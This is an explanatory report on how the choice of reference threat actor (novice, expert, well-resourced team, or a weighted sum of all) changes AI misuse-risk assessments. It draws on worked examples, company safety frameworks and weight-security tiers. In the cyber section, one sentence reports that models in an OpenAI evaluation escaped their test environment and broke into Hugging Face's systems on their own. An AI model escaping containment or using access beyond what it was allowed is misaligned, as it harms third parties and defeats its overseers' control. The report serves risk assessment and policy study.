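# Whose Means Count: Actor-Relative and Worst-Case-Actor Definitions of AI Risk

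## Misuse risk, thresholds and release decisions

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Developers test for this risk before they release a model, and the results depend heavily on who uses it. Suppose a company gives the same model and the same laboratory planning task to three kinds of user. A first-year biology student gets a fluent plan but cannot tell which steps are wrong. A trained virologist spots the errors, asks better questions and finishes in half the usual time. A well-funded team, whose programmers retrain the model on private data, gets further still. Whoever writes the safety rule for this model has to decide which user's result to base it on.

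A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use a model to cause serious harm. An actor's means are the skill, knowledge, money, equipment, time, access and helpers it can draw on. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US government's AI Safety Institute, traces misuse risk partly to the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors and partly to society's defences, so testing the model alone cannot determine the size of the risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares causing harm to getting over a gate with a ladder that each actor has already partly built from expertise, money, materials and staff. A model adds some of the missing rungs but not others, since it may explain how to enrich uranium but does not supply the centrifuges.

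### From a test to a decision

Assessing misuse risk starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do the harm, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what damage would follow. For biological and chemical weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests three example non-state actors: a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with PhD-level training, and an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to a laboratory. The same model ability can belong to several scenarios. For example, a criminal gang and a national intelligence service would use a tool that automatically finds software flaws for different purposes.

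Evaluators then test the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes three main methods. In an automated test, the model answers questions or carries out tasks by itself. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Such tests are easy to repeat, but no user takes part, so the score doesn't show who could act on the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help out of the model. The outcome depends on which specialists the developer hires and how much time they get, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare the red team's expertise and resources with those of the relevant threat actor, and to make the team's task easier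 if it has less of either.

A human uplift trial puts the user at the centre. Some participants attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without, and the researchers compare the two groups. Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm when the actor has the model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the actor could do without the model, using the internet, experts or other models. If researchers measure ability as the chance of completing a task, then:

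uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success at the baseline

Both terms on the right belong to a particular actor. They also depend on what the comparison group may use. A student who would otherwise have only a search engine will usually gain more from a new model than one who already has last year's. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the harmless substitutes researchers use instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

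Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails when someone asks it a plain question may succeed once a programmer connects it to specialist software or trains it on relevant examples. The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task on 3% of independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, in five tries, and 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, in a hundred. Zhang ties the choice between these figures to the time and money an actor can keep spending. An attacker whose software reports each failure at once can make a hundred tries, while someone who needs a week in the laboratory for each one probably cannot.

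Attackers may also have more resources or patience than the evaluators, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to allow for that gap when they interpret their results. A red team's success shows that at least one group can get a working attack out of the model, but its failure is harder to interpret because a better-equipped group might still succeed. In remarks that Zhang quotes, the machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

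Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or limits on release. Bengio and colleagues give a typical example of such an if-then commitment. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that crossing the threshold shows the model could enable extreme harm without extra protection. The developer must still judge whether its added safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to go ahead.

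Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks and revise them often. In the first version of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the framework in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

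Developers often act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Zhang cites Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs". A state programme has laboratories and scientists that a novice lacks, so evidence about whether a model helps one is only weak evidence about whether it helps the other.

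### Forms of access

Developers usually choose among several ways to let people use a model, and each leaves them with a different amount of control afterwards.

| Form of access | What people outside the company can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, unless they steal the model or work with an insider | Choose which employees may use it, log what they do, stop using it |
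| Access for vetted partners | Selected organisations use or test the model | Choose the partners, watch their use, withdraw access |
| Hosted access | Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), and some can pay to adapt the model | Filter requests and answers, monitor use, ban accounts, change the safeguards, shut the service down |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can run, modify, copy and pass on the model | Publish a new version or a warning, which users may ignore |

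Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Until then, a developer who has misjudged a threat actor can still correct the mistake by blocking accounts or strengthening filters, but the developer cannot recall copies once the weights are public. Websites that host models can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined actor can keep a private copy or find one elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities.

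Hosted access gives less protection than the table might suggest. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers who can fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on their own examples, can sometimes override its safeguards. The developer can still see such customers, though, and cut them off.

Public weights also let one actor benefit from another's means. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and observe that ordinary users need not do any difficult engineering themselves. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which an ordinary user can then download. The student in the opening example would then have a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, but would still lack a virologist's practical skills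 and a laboratory.

A developer can release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 this way. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In the early stages, a developer can learn how people use the model and still change its release plans.

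### Biological and cyber misuse

The argument over whose means count is sharpest in two domains, which differ in how much work the model leaves to the human.

To make a biological weapon, an actor needs organisms or synthetic DNA, equipment, practised technique and a way to release it. A model can contribute instructions, designs and troubleshooting advice. According to a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, but a person still has to carry the procedure out. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which sixteen worked. This was a considerable advance, but it took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it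 is much better evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do than of what a novice could.

Experts disagree about where the biological danger mainly lies. Some worry most about novices, because there are many of them and a model might supply knowledge that used to take years to acquire. Others expect a larger effect among people who already have training and equipment, because a model could make them faster or more ambitious. Bengio and colleagues treat the question as open.

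Cyber misuse happens entirely on computers, so a model can read code, search for a flaw, write a program that exploits it and learn at once whether the attempt worked. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can finish on their own had been doubling every few months. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, carrying out much of the intrusion on their own. The more of an attack a model can carry out alone, the less the operator's skill limits the damage. An unskilled attacker may then come much closer to matching an expert than they could in a laboratory, although money, computing power and knowledge of the target can still separate them.

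### How the choice of actor changes the verdict

The invented figures below quantify the opening example by giving each actor's chance of completing some dangerous task within a fixed time.

| Actor | At the baseline | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Trained virologist | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Well-funded team | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

Suppose the capability threshold is an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the rule is about students, the model falls well below the threshold and the company can release it without extra safeguards, but the same model exceeds the threshold for virologists. For the strongest actor, the team, it falls below the threshold again, because the team could nearly always do the task anyway. A rule based on the chance of success with the model, rather than the increase over the baseline, would instead make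 the team the most alarming of the three, at 90%. Someone who cares about proportions could also object that the student's chance has risen fivefold, and that there are far more first-year students than virologists.

Better measurement would not remove the disagreement, because people on every side of it could accept every figure in the table. Zhang makes a similar point about tests that aim to be realistic. Realism is "an actor-relative property", and a developer who has not said which attacker a test imitates cannot check whether the imitation is good. A company that uses the novice as its standard might release a model that makes trained people much more dangerous, while one that looks at the final ability of the best-equipped team might withhold a useful model from everyone over an attack that the team could have carried out without it.

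The reference actor is the actor whose means a rule or test uses to judge risk. Data protection lawyers have long argued over whose means count in deciding whether data identify a person. People who write rules for AI face a similar choice between a particular actor, such as the intended user or a named kind of attacker, and the most dangerous actor who might plausibly get hold of the model.

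## Four answers to the question of whose means count

There are at least four ways for a rule about dangerous AI to define whose means count. It can count the means of whoever holds or deploys the model, of one kind of threat actor chosen in advance, of the most dangerous plausible actor, or of all actors together, with more weight on those who try more often. A few symbols make the differences exact.

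Suppose an assessor sorts everyone who might misuse a model into classes, such as novices or state laboratories. For any class a:

- n(a) is the number of attempts the class makes each year.
- s₀(a) is the chance that an attempt succeeds at the baseline, without the model.
- s₁(a) is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model.
- H(a) is the harm that one success causes, in deaths, dollars or some other unit.

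The uplift for a class is then s₁ − s₀, and the four rules use it as follows.

| Rule | Whose means count | What the assessor works out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Holder rule | Whoever holds or deploys the model | s₁ − s₀ for the holder's class |
| 2. Named-actor rule | One threat actor, named in the rule | s₁ − s₀ for that class |
| 3. Worst-case rule | The most dangerous plausible actor | The maximum of s₁ − s₀, or of s₁, over all plausible classes |
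| 4. Weighted-sum rule | Every actor, in proportion to how often it tries | The sum of n(s₁ − s₀)H over all classes |

The holder rule and the named-actor rule use the same formula but choose the class of actor differently. Under the holder rule, the class changes whenever the model changes hands, while a named class stays the same until someone rewrites the rule. Both rules are actor-relative because the same model can be dangerous with respect to a state laboratory and harmless with respect to a student.

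The worst-case rule gives one verdict for each model, determined by the single class of actors at the top of the list. The weighted-sum rule also gives one verdict, but it has no reference actor. A class of limited ability that makes many attempts can contribute far more to the total than a very able class that seldom tries. The weighted-sum rule is therefore neither an actor-relative nor a worst-case-actor definition.

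### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They assume that a success causes the same harm whoever achieves it, so H drops out of the comparison.

| Class | Attempts per year | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Increase | Ratio | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Trained individuals | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.1 |
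| Well-resourced group | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.002 |

Under the holder rule, the answer is 0.001 while a novice has the model and 0.02 once a trained person has it. Under the named-actor rule, whoever writes the rule picks one of these two numbers.

Under the worst-case rule, trained individuals and the well-resourced group tie for the largest increase, but the group's final ability, 0.52, is far higher. Under the weighted-sum rule, novices and trained individuals add the same amount, and the group adds one-fiftieth as much as either. Across all three classes, expected successes rise from 0.11 to about 0.31 a year, or from one every nine years to one every three.

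This last ranking depends heavily on assuming equal harm. If one success by the group did fifty times as much damage as one by a novice, all three classes would contribute equally. The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although more people might try if a model could help them. If novices made 200 attempts instead of 100 once they had the model, they would add 0.21 successes a year, more than double the figure in the table.

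Researchers who estimate risk in this way usually let these other quantities vary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as how often a harmful chain of events begins, times the chance that it runs to completion, times the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. In its models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. Attackers' gains did not consistently rise or fall with their skill, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase in expected damage.

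Those results are only weak evidence about real attackers. Language models playing security experts supplied most of the estimates, and the researchers kept only cases in which they expected AI to help. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model changes only the chance of success.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, gives a biological example. It considers individuals or groups of up to five people who build a virus to start an epidemic, and a hypothetical future AI that can coach them in laboratory work and help them plan the attack. The last column below is the product of Righetti's central estimates.

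| Class | People | Share able to make the virus | Share of those who would try in a year | Able people who try, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 per million, unchanged | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million | 0.002 → 0.040 |

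The PhDs have the highest final ability and the largest increase in percentage points, so they are the worst-case actors under either form of the rule. But the graduates account for nearly three quarters of the growth in the last column because there are so many of them. After allowing for people the authorities stop and outbreaks that die out, Righetti estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the AI and about 1% with it.

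The drawback of the weighted sum is that someone has to estimate how many people would try. Righetti's 90% range for the figure with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a nearly hundredfold spread. In the cyber study, nine security experts made estimates for one of the attacks, and their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. Part of that difference arises because probabilities, unlike headcounts, cannot exceed 1. Even so, an assessor who uses one of the other three rules can leave out the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage.

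### Two meanings of "worst case"

The "worst case" may mean the actor with the highest final ability (the maximum of s₁) or the actor with the largest increase in ability (the maximum of s₁ − s₀). Final ability measures how dangerous an attacker would be with the model, but the increase is a better guide to what a developer would prevent by withholding the model, because it measures only the danger the model adds.

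Righetti similarly distinguishes between spreading known skills to more people and extending what the most skilled can do. His report is about the spread of skills. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to change the outcome. He therefore suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk, since well-equipped groups and states would add to it.

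The classes may also gain different things. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart by an AI security company, pairs levels of expertise with the kinds of help a model could give. A technical person who is not a security expert might become able to run a whole attack, a criminal organisation might reach well-defended targets, and a state might find entirely new forms of attack. A test built around one fixed task could easily miss some of these gains. If a state agency can already complete the task every time, its measured gain is zero, even if the model would let it do something nobody has done before.

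Even the phrase "largest increase" depends on how researchers measure the increase. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units. By this measure, the novices in the worked example have the largest increase, an elevenfold gain, although they still fail more than 99.8% of the time.

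When the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. The flag is a useful reason to look closer, but it is the same whether a novice's chance rose from zero to one in a million or from zero to one in two, so an assessor still needs to know s₁.

Vaccaro and colleagues also distinguish the worst-case uplift for determined bad actors from the average improvement for typical users. A small average gain can include large gains for a few people. If 95 people in a trial gain nothing and five gain 40 percentage points each, the average gain is two points.

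### Who counts as plausible

The worst-case rule has little content until someone limits which actors count as "plausible". An actor with unlimited money, time and expertise succeeds with or without the model, so s₀ and s₁ are both 1. If the rule measures final ability, this actor gives every model the maximum score, including one that can only add numbers. If the rule measures the increase, this actor doesn't affect the score, because its increase is 1 − 1 = 0.

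The increase is still open to the same problem. An assessor could imagine an actor who has the organism, a laboratory and a way to release the organism, and who lacks only a single instruction that the model supplies. The model would raise this actor's chance of success from 0 to 1. An assessor could imagine such an actor for almost any model or textbook.

One way to set a limit is to use past cases. The example categories in Murray and colleagues' general methodology give 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They keep the combinations that have been common historically, remove unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and add a few new ones for variety. Others can check the choice against the historical record, but that record shows what people could do before they had the model.

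Anyone who bases a limit on history also has to choose between the typical case and the most extreme one. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. A limit set at the cost of a typical plot would exclude both the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin, which cost about $69 million.

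Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If fifty years pass without a given kind of attack, its yearly probability could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Both of Righetti's central estimates, with and without AI, are well below that, so the record doesn't rule out either one.

A budget is easier to turn into a test, because evaluators can spend the same amount on computing power and specialists and see what they achieve. But money alone is a poor measure of an actor's means. Righetti gives non-experts and highly skilled individuals the same budget, between $10,000 and $1 million, and separates them by training and by access to a university laboratory. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000, relevant training and the use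 of a shared laboratory. A definition that only capped money would not distinguish this person from an amateur with the same budget.

The assessor could instead ignore any class that is unlikely to try. In the worked example, a cut-off of one attempt every five years removes the well-resourced group, which tries once a decade, while a cut-off of one every twenty years keeps it. The assessor must then estimate n, which the worst-case rule did not require. The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides people into classes. Trained individuals make five attempts a year as one class, but if the assessor splits them into fifty specialities of equal size, each speciality makes one attempt every ten years and falls below the five-year cut-off.

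The strongest actor is also not always the one most likely to act. Anthropic's policy of April 2026, in a passage that Zhang quotes, refers to the "strongest and most plausible" threat actors. In the worked example, the group is the strongest actor, but a novice is the most likely to try in any given year.

Other researchers have tried to infer which actors are plausible attackers from how difficult the attack is. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. In their model, powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step. A successful attack is therefore most likely to come from a powerful actor when the chain is long, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the chain gets shorter.

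Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of completing any given step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. If success takes two steps, the expected number of successes is 400 for the weak actors combined and 0.81 for the strong one. If it takes ten steps, those numbers fall to about 0.001 and 0.35. An AI model that takes over some of the steps could therefore shift much of the risk towards weaker actors, even if it gave everyone the same help.

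Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one holds actors back most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is overwhelmingly harder than the rest. To cause a global catastrophe, he reasons, an engineered organism must be new to its victims and spread by itself. Its makers cannot calculate from its genes how it will spread, because this depends mostly on the people and places it reaches. They would have to test it in realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive, and neither better biotechnology nor a very capable AI can supply the missing data. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm belong on the list.

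If he is right, novices are irrelevant to this threat however many of them try. But he offers no measurements to support his claim that spread testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and his argument covers only new organisms with global effects. Righetti counts any outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, and a known virus would be enough to cause one. The two can disagree about novices partly because they are considering different disasters, so an assessor has to specify the harm before listing plausible actors.

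### Stolen models, hired experts and pooled skills

Suppose a hospital runs a powerful biology model on its own computers. The staff are careful, but a thief could copy the weights. The holder rule handles this case badly. An assessor who looks only at the hospital's means may rate the model as extremely dangerous, because the hospital employs virologists and owns a laboratory. If the assessor also considers that the hospital has no wish to harm anyone, the model no longer counts as dangerous, however poor the hospital's security is. A theft would then change the rating even though the model stayed the same.

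Assessors who use the named-actor or worst-case rule often assume that the actor has access to the model. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities. Under that assumption, a model with restricted access gets the same verdict as one that anybody can download, so the hospital gets no credit for restricting access.

The weighted sum can take account of them with one more factor, q(a), the chance that class a gets hold of the model:

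added harm per year = sum of q × n × (s₁ − s₀) × H

If only the well-resourced group in the worked example could rob the hospital, with a 30% chance of success, the theft would add 0.3 × 0.002, or 0.0006, successes a year. If there were also a 1% chance that a stolen copy ended up on the open internet, novices and trained individuals would add 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, more than three times as much. The thief's own plans may therefore matter less than whether the copy spreads to others.

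In a remark Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects actors with low or medium resources to gain most from help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and considers them unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing model weights. That is a sensible argument for lower security, as long as nobody who can steal the weights passes them on to these actors.

A weak actor's means are also hard to define when it can hire a strong one. An actor's means include its helpers, so Zhang counts staff and outside services among the things money can buy. In one scenario in the cyber study, attackers start by buying stolen passwords instead of breaking in themselves. A similar problem arises in data protection law when someone who cannot identify a person from a file could get the missing details from somebody else.

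An assessor should count a hired helper in both the baseline and the estimate with the model. If a novice who hires a trained helper has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it, the increase is two percentage points. Comparing the helper using the model with the novice working alone, who has a 0.01% chance, would give an increase of 2.99 points and credit the model with skill that the novice had paid for.

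Hiring can also fail, because an expert may refuse or call the police. If the novice finds a willing expert one time in ten, the chance of success is about 0.11% without the model and 0.40% with it. This increase of 0.29 percentage points is nearly three times that of a novice with no chance of hiring an expert, but much smaller than the trained person's. A named-actor rule that describes its novice only by education omits the chance of hiring an expert.

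Many weak actors can also combine. The weighted sum works well enough if they act separately. A hundred novices who each have a 0.11% chance of success with the model have about a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 1% without the model.

People who combine their skills can succeed far more often than any of them would alone. Suppose a task has three necessary steps, and each of three people has a 50% chance of completing one step and a 5% chance at each of the other two. Anyone who tries alone succeeds about once in 800 attempts. If each person takes the step they know best, the team succeeds once in eight. Zhang adds that organisations can survive setbacks and pass on what they learn, which a lone individual cannot do so easily, though each new recruit is another person who might reveal the plan. An assessor should treat such a team as a separate class of actor rather than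 count its members individually.

The model may also substitute for the colleagues a lone individual lacks. Suppose it brings anyone up to a 30% chance at any step they are bad at. The individual's chance then rises from 0.125% to 4.5%, a 36-fold gain, while the team's chance stays at 12.5% because each member already had a better than 30% chance at their own step. Vaccaro and colleagues allow researchers to test either individuals or groups, but in this case researchers would find a large uplift if they tested individuals and none if they tested teams.

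## The threat actors named in company safety frameworks

Most AI companies that publish a safety framework use some form of the named-actor rule, and they usually name several actors. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published frameworks by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker from the passages on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker in either area.

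Some of the wording has changed since Zhang's survey. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the third since then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and supplements its older Preparedness Framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google's current framework both date from April 2026. A GovAI researcher analyses Google's in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The table below draws on these documents and, for the other companies, on the versions Zhang used.

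| Company and date | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known weapons: people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. New weapons: a well-resourced team | No cyber threshold |
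| G42, February 2025 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google, April 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors (September 2025 version) |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | An expert, or a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | No attacker; the thresholds refer to cost and time |
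| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low-skilled actors, people with a science education, and PhD-level experts | Low-skilled to medium-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI, undated | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts | Small organisations; no human attacker at the top tier |

Most of the companies in the table do not release their models' weights. MiniMax and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, have published little about which threat actors concern them, and Zhang points out that such developers have the most to lose from a misjudgement because they cannot withdraw a model. Meta's framework, however, covers open releases, and Z.AI helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which distinguishes four levels of user.

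### Who counts as a novice

A civil engineer with a bachelor's degree and no experience of biology would be a suitable participant in a company's trial under some of these policies, but perhaps not under others. Amazon's wording covers her, but it also covers someone who left school at sixteen. Anthropic's covers her because she has a technical degree. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which leaves open whether civil engineering is relevant. She doesn't meet G42's description because she has no experience of biology.

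Righetti estimates that people with less training outnumber science and engineering graduates ten to one but are much less likely to be able to make a virus.

Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons specifies only the attackers' educational background, not their money or time. An earlier Anthropic policy, which the industry body Frontier Model Forum reproduced in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. In the same brief, the Forum reported full consensus among its members that developers should measure how much a model helps low-skilled actors develop biological weapons.

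### Experts and new weapons

Several companies pair each actor with a particular kind of weapon. Microsoft's framework is the clearest example.

| Microsoft's risk level | Low-skilled actor | Medium-skilled actor | PhD-level expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | – | – | Some assistance with a known threat |
| High | – | Meaningful uplift with a known threat | Meaningful uplift with a new threat |
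| Critical | Much lower barriers to a known threat | – | Meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous new threat |

The rule requires a less novel weapon when the actor is less skilled. This is a reasonable way to combine several reference actors, but it leaves a gap. Read literally, the rule would place a model that greatly helped trained biologists make a known pathogen only at the medium level, because the higher levels mention experts only in connection with new threats. Righetti estimated a gain of this kind for biology PhDs. Meta does cover this case, with a threat scenario in which a well-resourced group of skilled people produces an existing high-impact agent.

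Anthropic has changed its expert threat actor twice. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and since May 2026 it has been a "well-resourced team". A footnote describes this team as having millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.

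This actor has nearly everything except the skill the model might supply, much like the invented actor who lacked a single instruction. To avoid arbitrarily invented actors, Anthropic considers only teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". It is hard to tell from the change of actor alone whether the May revision made the threshold stricter, because a richer team can do more both with and without the model.

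### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

In its later report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though they could do the most damage. The Forum suggests that these attackers may gain less at first and pay more attention to international norms. Microsoft is a partial exception because its critical level includes a "well-resourced and expert actor" who uses the model to attack well-defended targets.

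Meta, by contrast, mentions human experts to show how difficult a task is. One of its scenarios, in which the attacker could be anyone, concerns software flaws that expert teams would need at least a month to find, and that a model could find and exploit for much less money or time.

OpenAI's two frameworks define high cyber capability slightly differently. In the Preparedness Framework, a model qualifies if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers of any kind from working on a larger scale. The corresponding tier of the Frontier Governance Framework specifies uplift to "small organizations". In both, a model reaches the highest level if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier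 of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra.

When a model does all the work, every class of actor has about the same chance of success with it (s₁), so the class with the lowest chance without it gains the most. Money still matters, though. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when researchers let them process more text, which costs more.

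Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cyber concerns. A company's framework is therefore an incomplete guide to the attackers that company worries about.

### Who could steal the weights

A company also needs a reference actor when it decides how well to guard a model's weights, and this actor may be quite different from the one in its capability thresholds. The actor can also vary widely within one policy. Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help with known weapons, but protect models that could automate AI research against teams backed by leading states and against insiders, including a company's own chief executive.

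Companies often describe thieves using five tiers from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. RAND calls them levels of operational capacity (OC):

- OC1 covers amateur attempts.
- OC2 covers opportunistic efforts by professionals. RAND's example, as Zhang summarises it, is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.
- OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
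- OC4 covers standard operations by institutions with leading cyber capabilities.
- OC5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

RAND also defines matching security levels. Until this year Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, although a level 2 defence is not designed to stop an OC3 group. Its September 2025 framework defended this choice for CBRN capabilities on the grounds that the actors who would gain most have low or medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights as an OC3 group could. The argument also depends on the assumption that groups who can steal the weights would neither do much harm with them nor pass them on.

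Whether poorly resourced actors gain most depends partly on how gains are measured. In Righetti's figures, biology PhDs gain more percentage points than science graduates but proportionally less. Even if the weakest actors gain most, stronger ones may still gain enough to matter. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all have thresholds for experts or well-resourced groups.

Some of these actors might be able to carry out the theft, despite the claim that they could not. RAND puts insiders in the same tier as crime syndicates (OC3), but an employee with access to the weights doesn't need a syndicate's staff or budget, so someone with few resources for making a weapon could still be an OC3 threat. AI models may also let weaker groups attempt thefts that used to be beyond their abilities.

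The assumption that thieves would keep the weights to themselves is the most doubtful. Even a small risk of a leak can outweigh what the thief would do, as the hospital example showed. Anyone with the weights can also remove most safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) observed when it introduced its security levels. A leaked copy would therefore give poorly resourced actors the model's help without its refusals.

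*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, raises Google's earlier standard by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. These actors roughly match RAND's OC3. The CBRN threshold still concerns actors with low to medium resources, so Google now plans for more capable thieves but has not changed its view of who would misuse the model.

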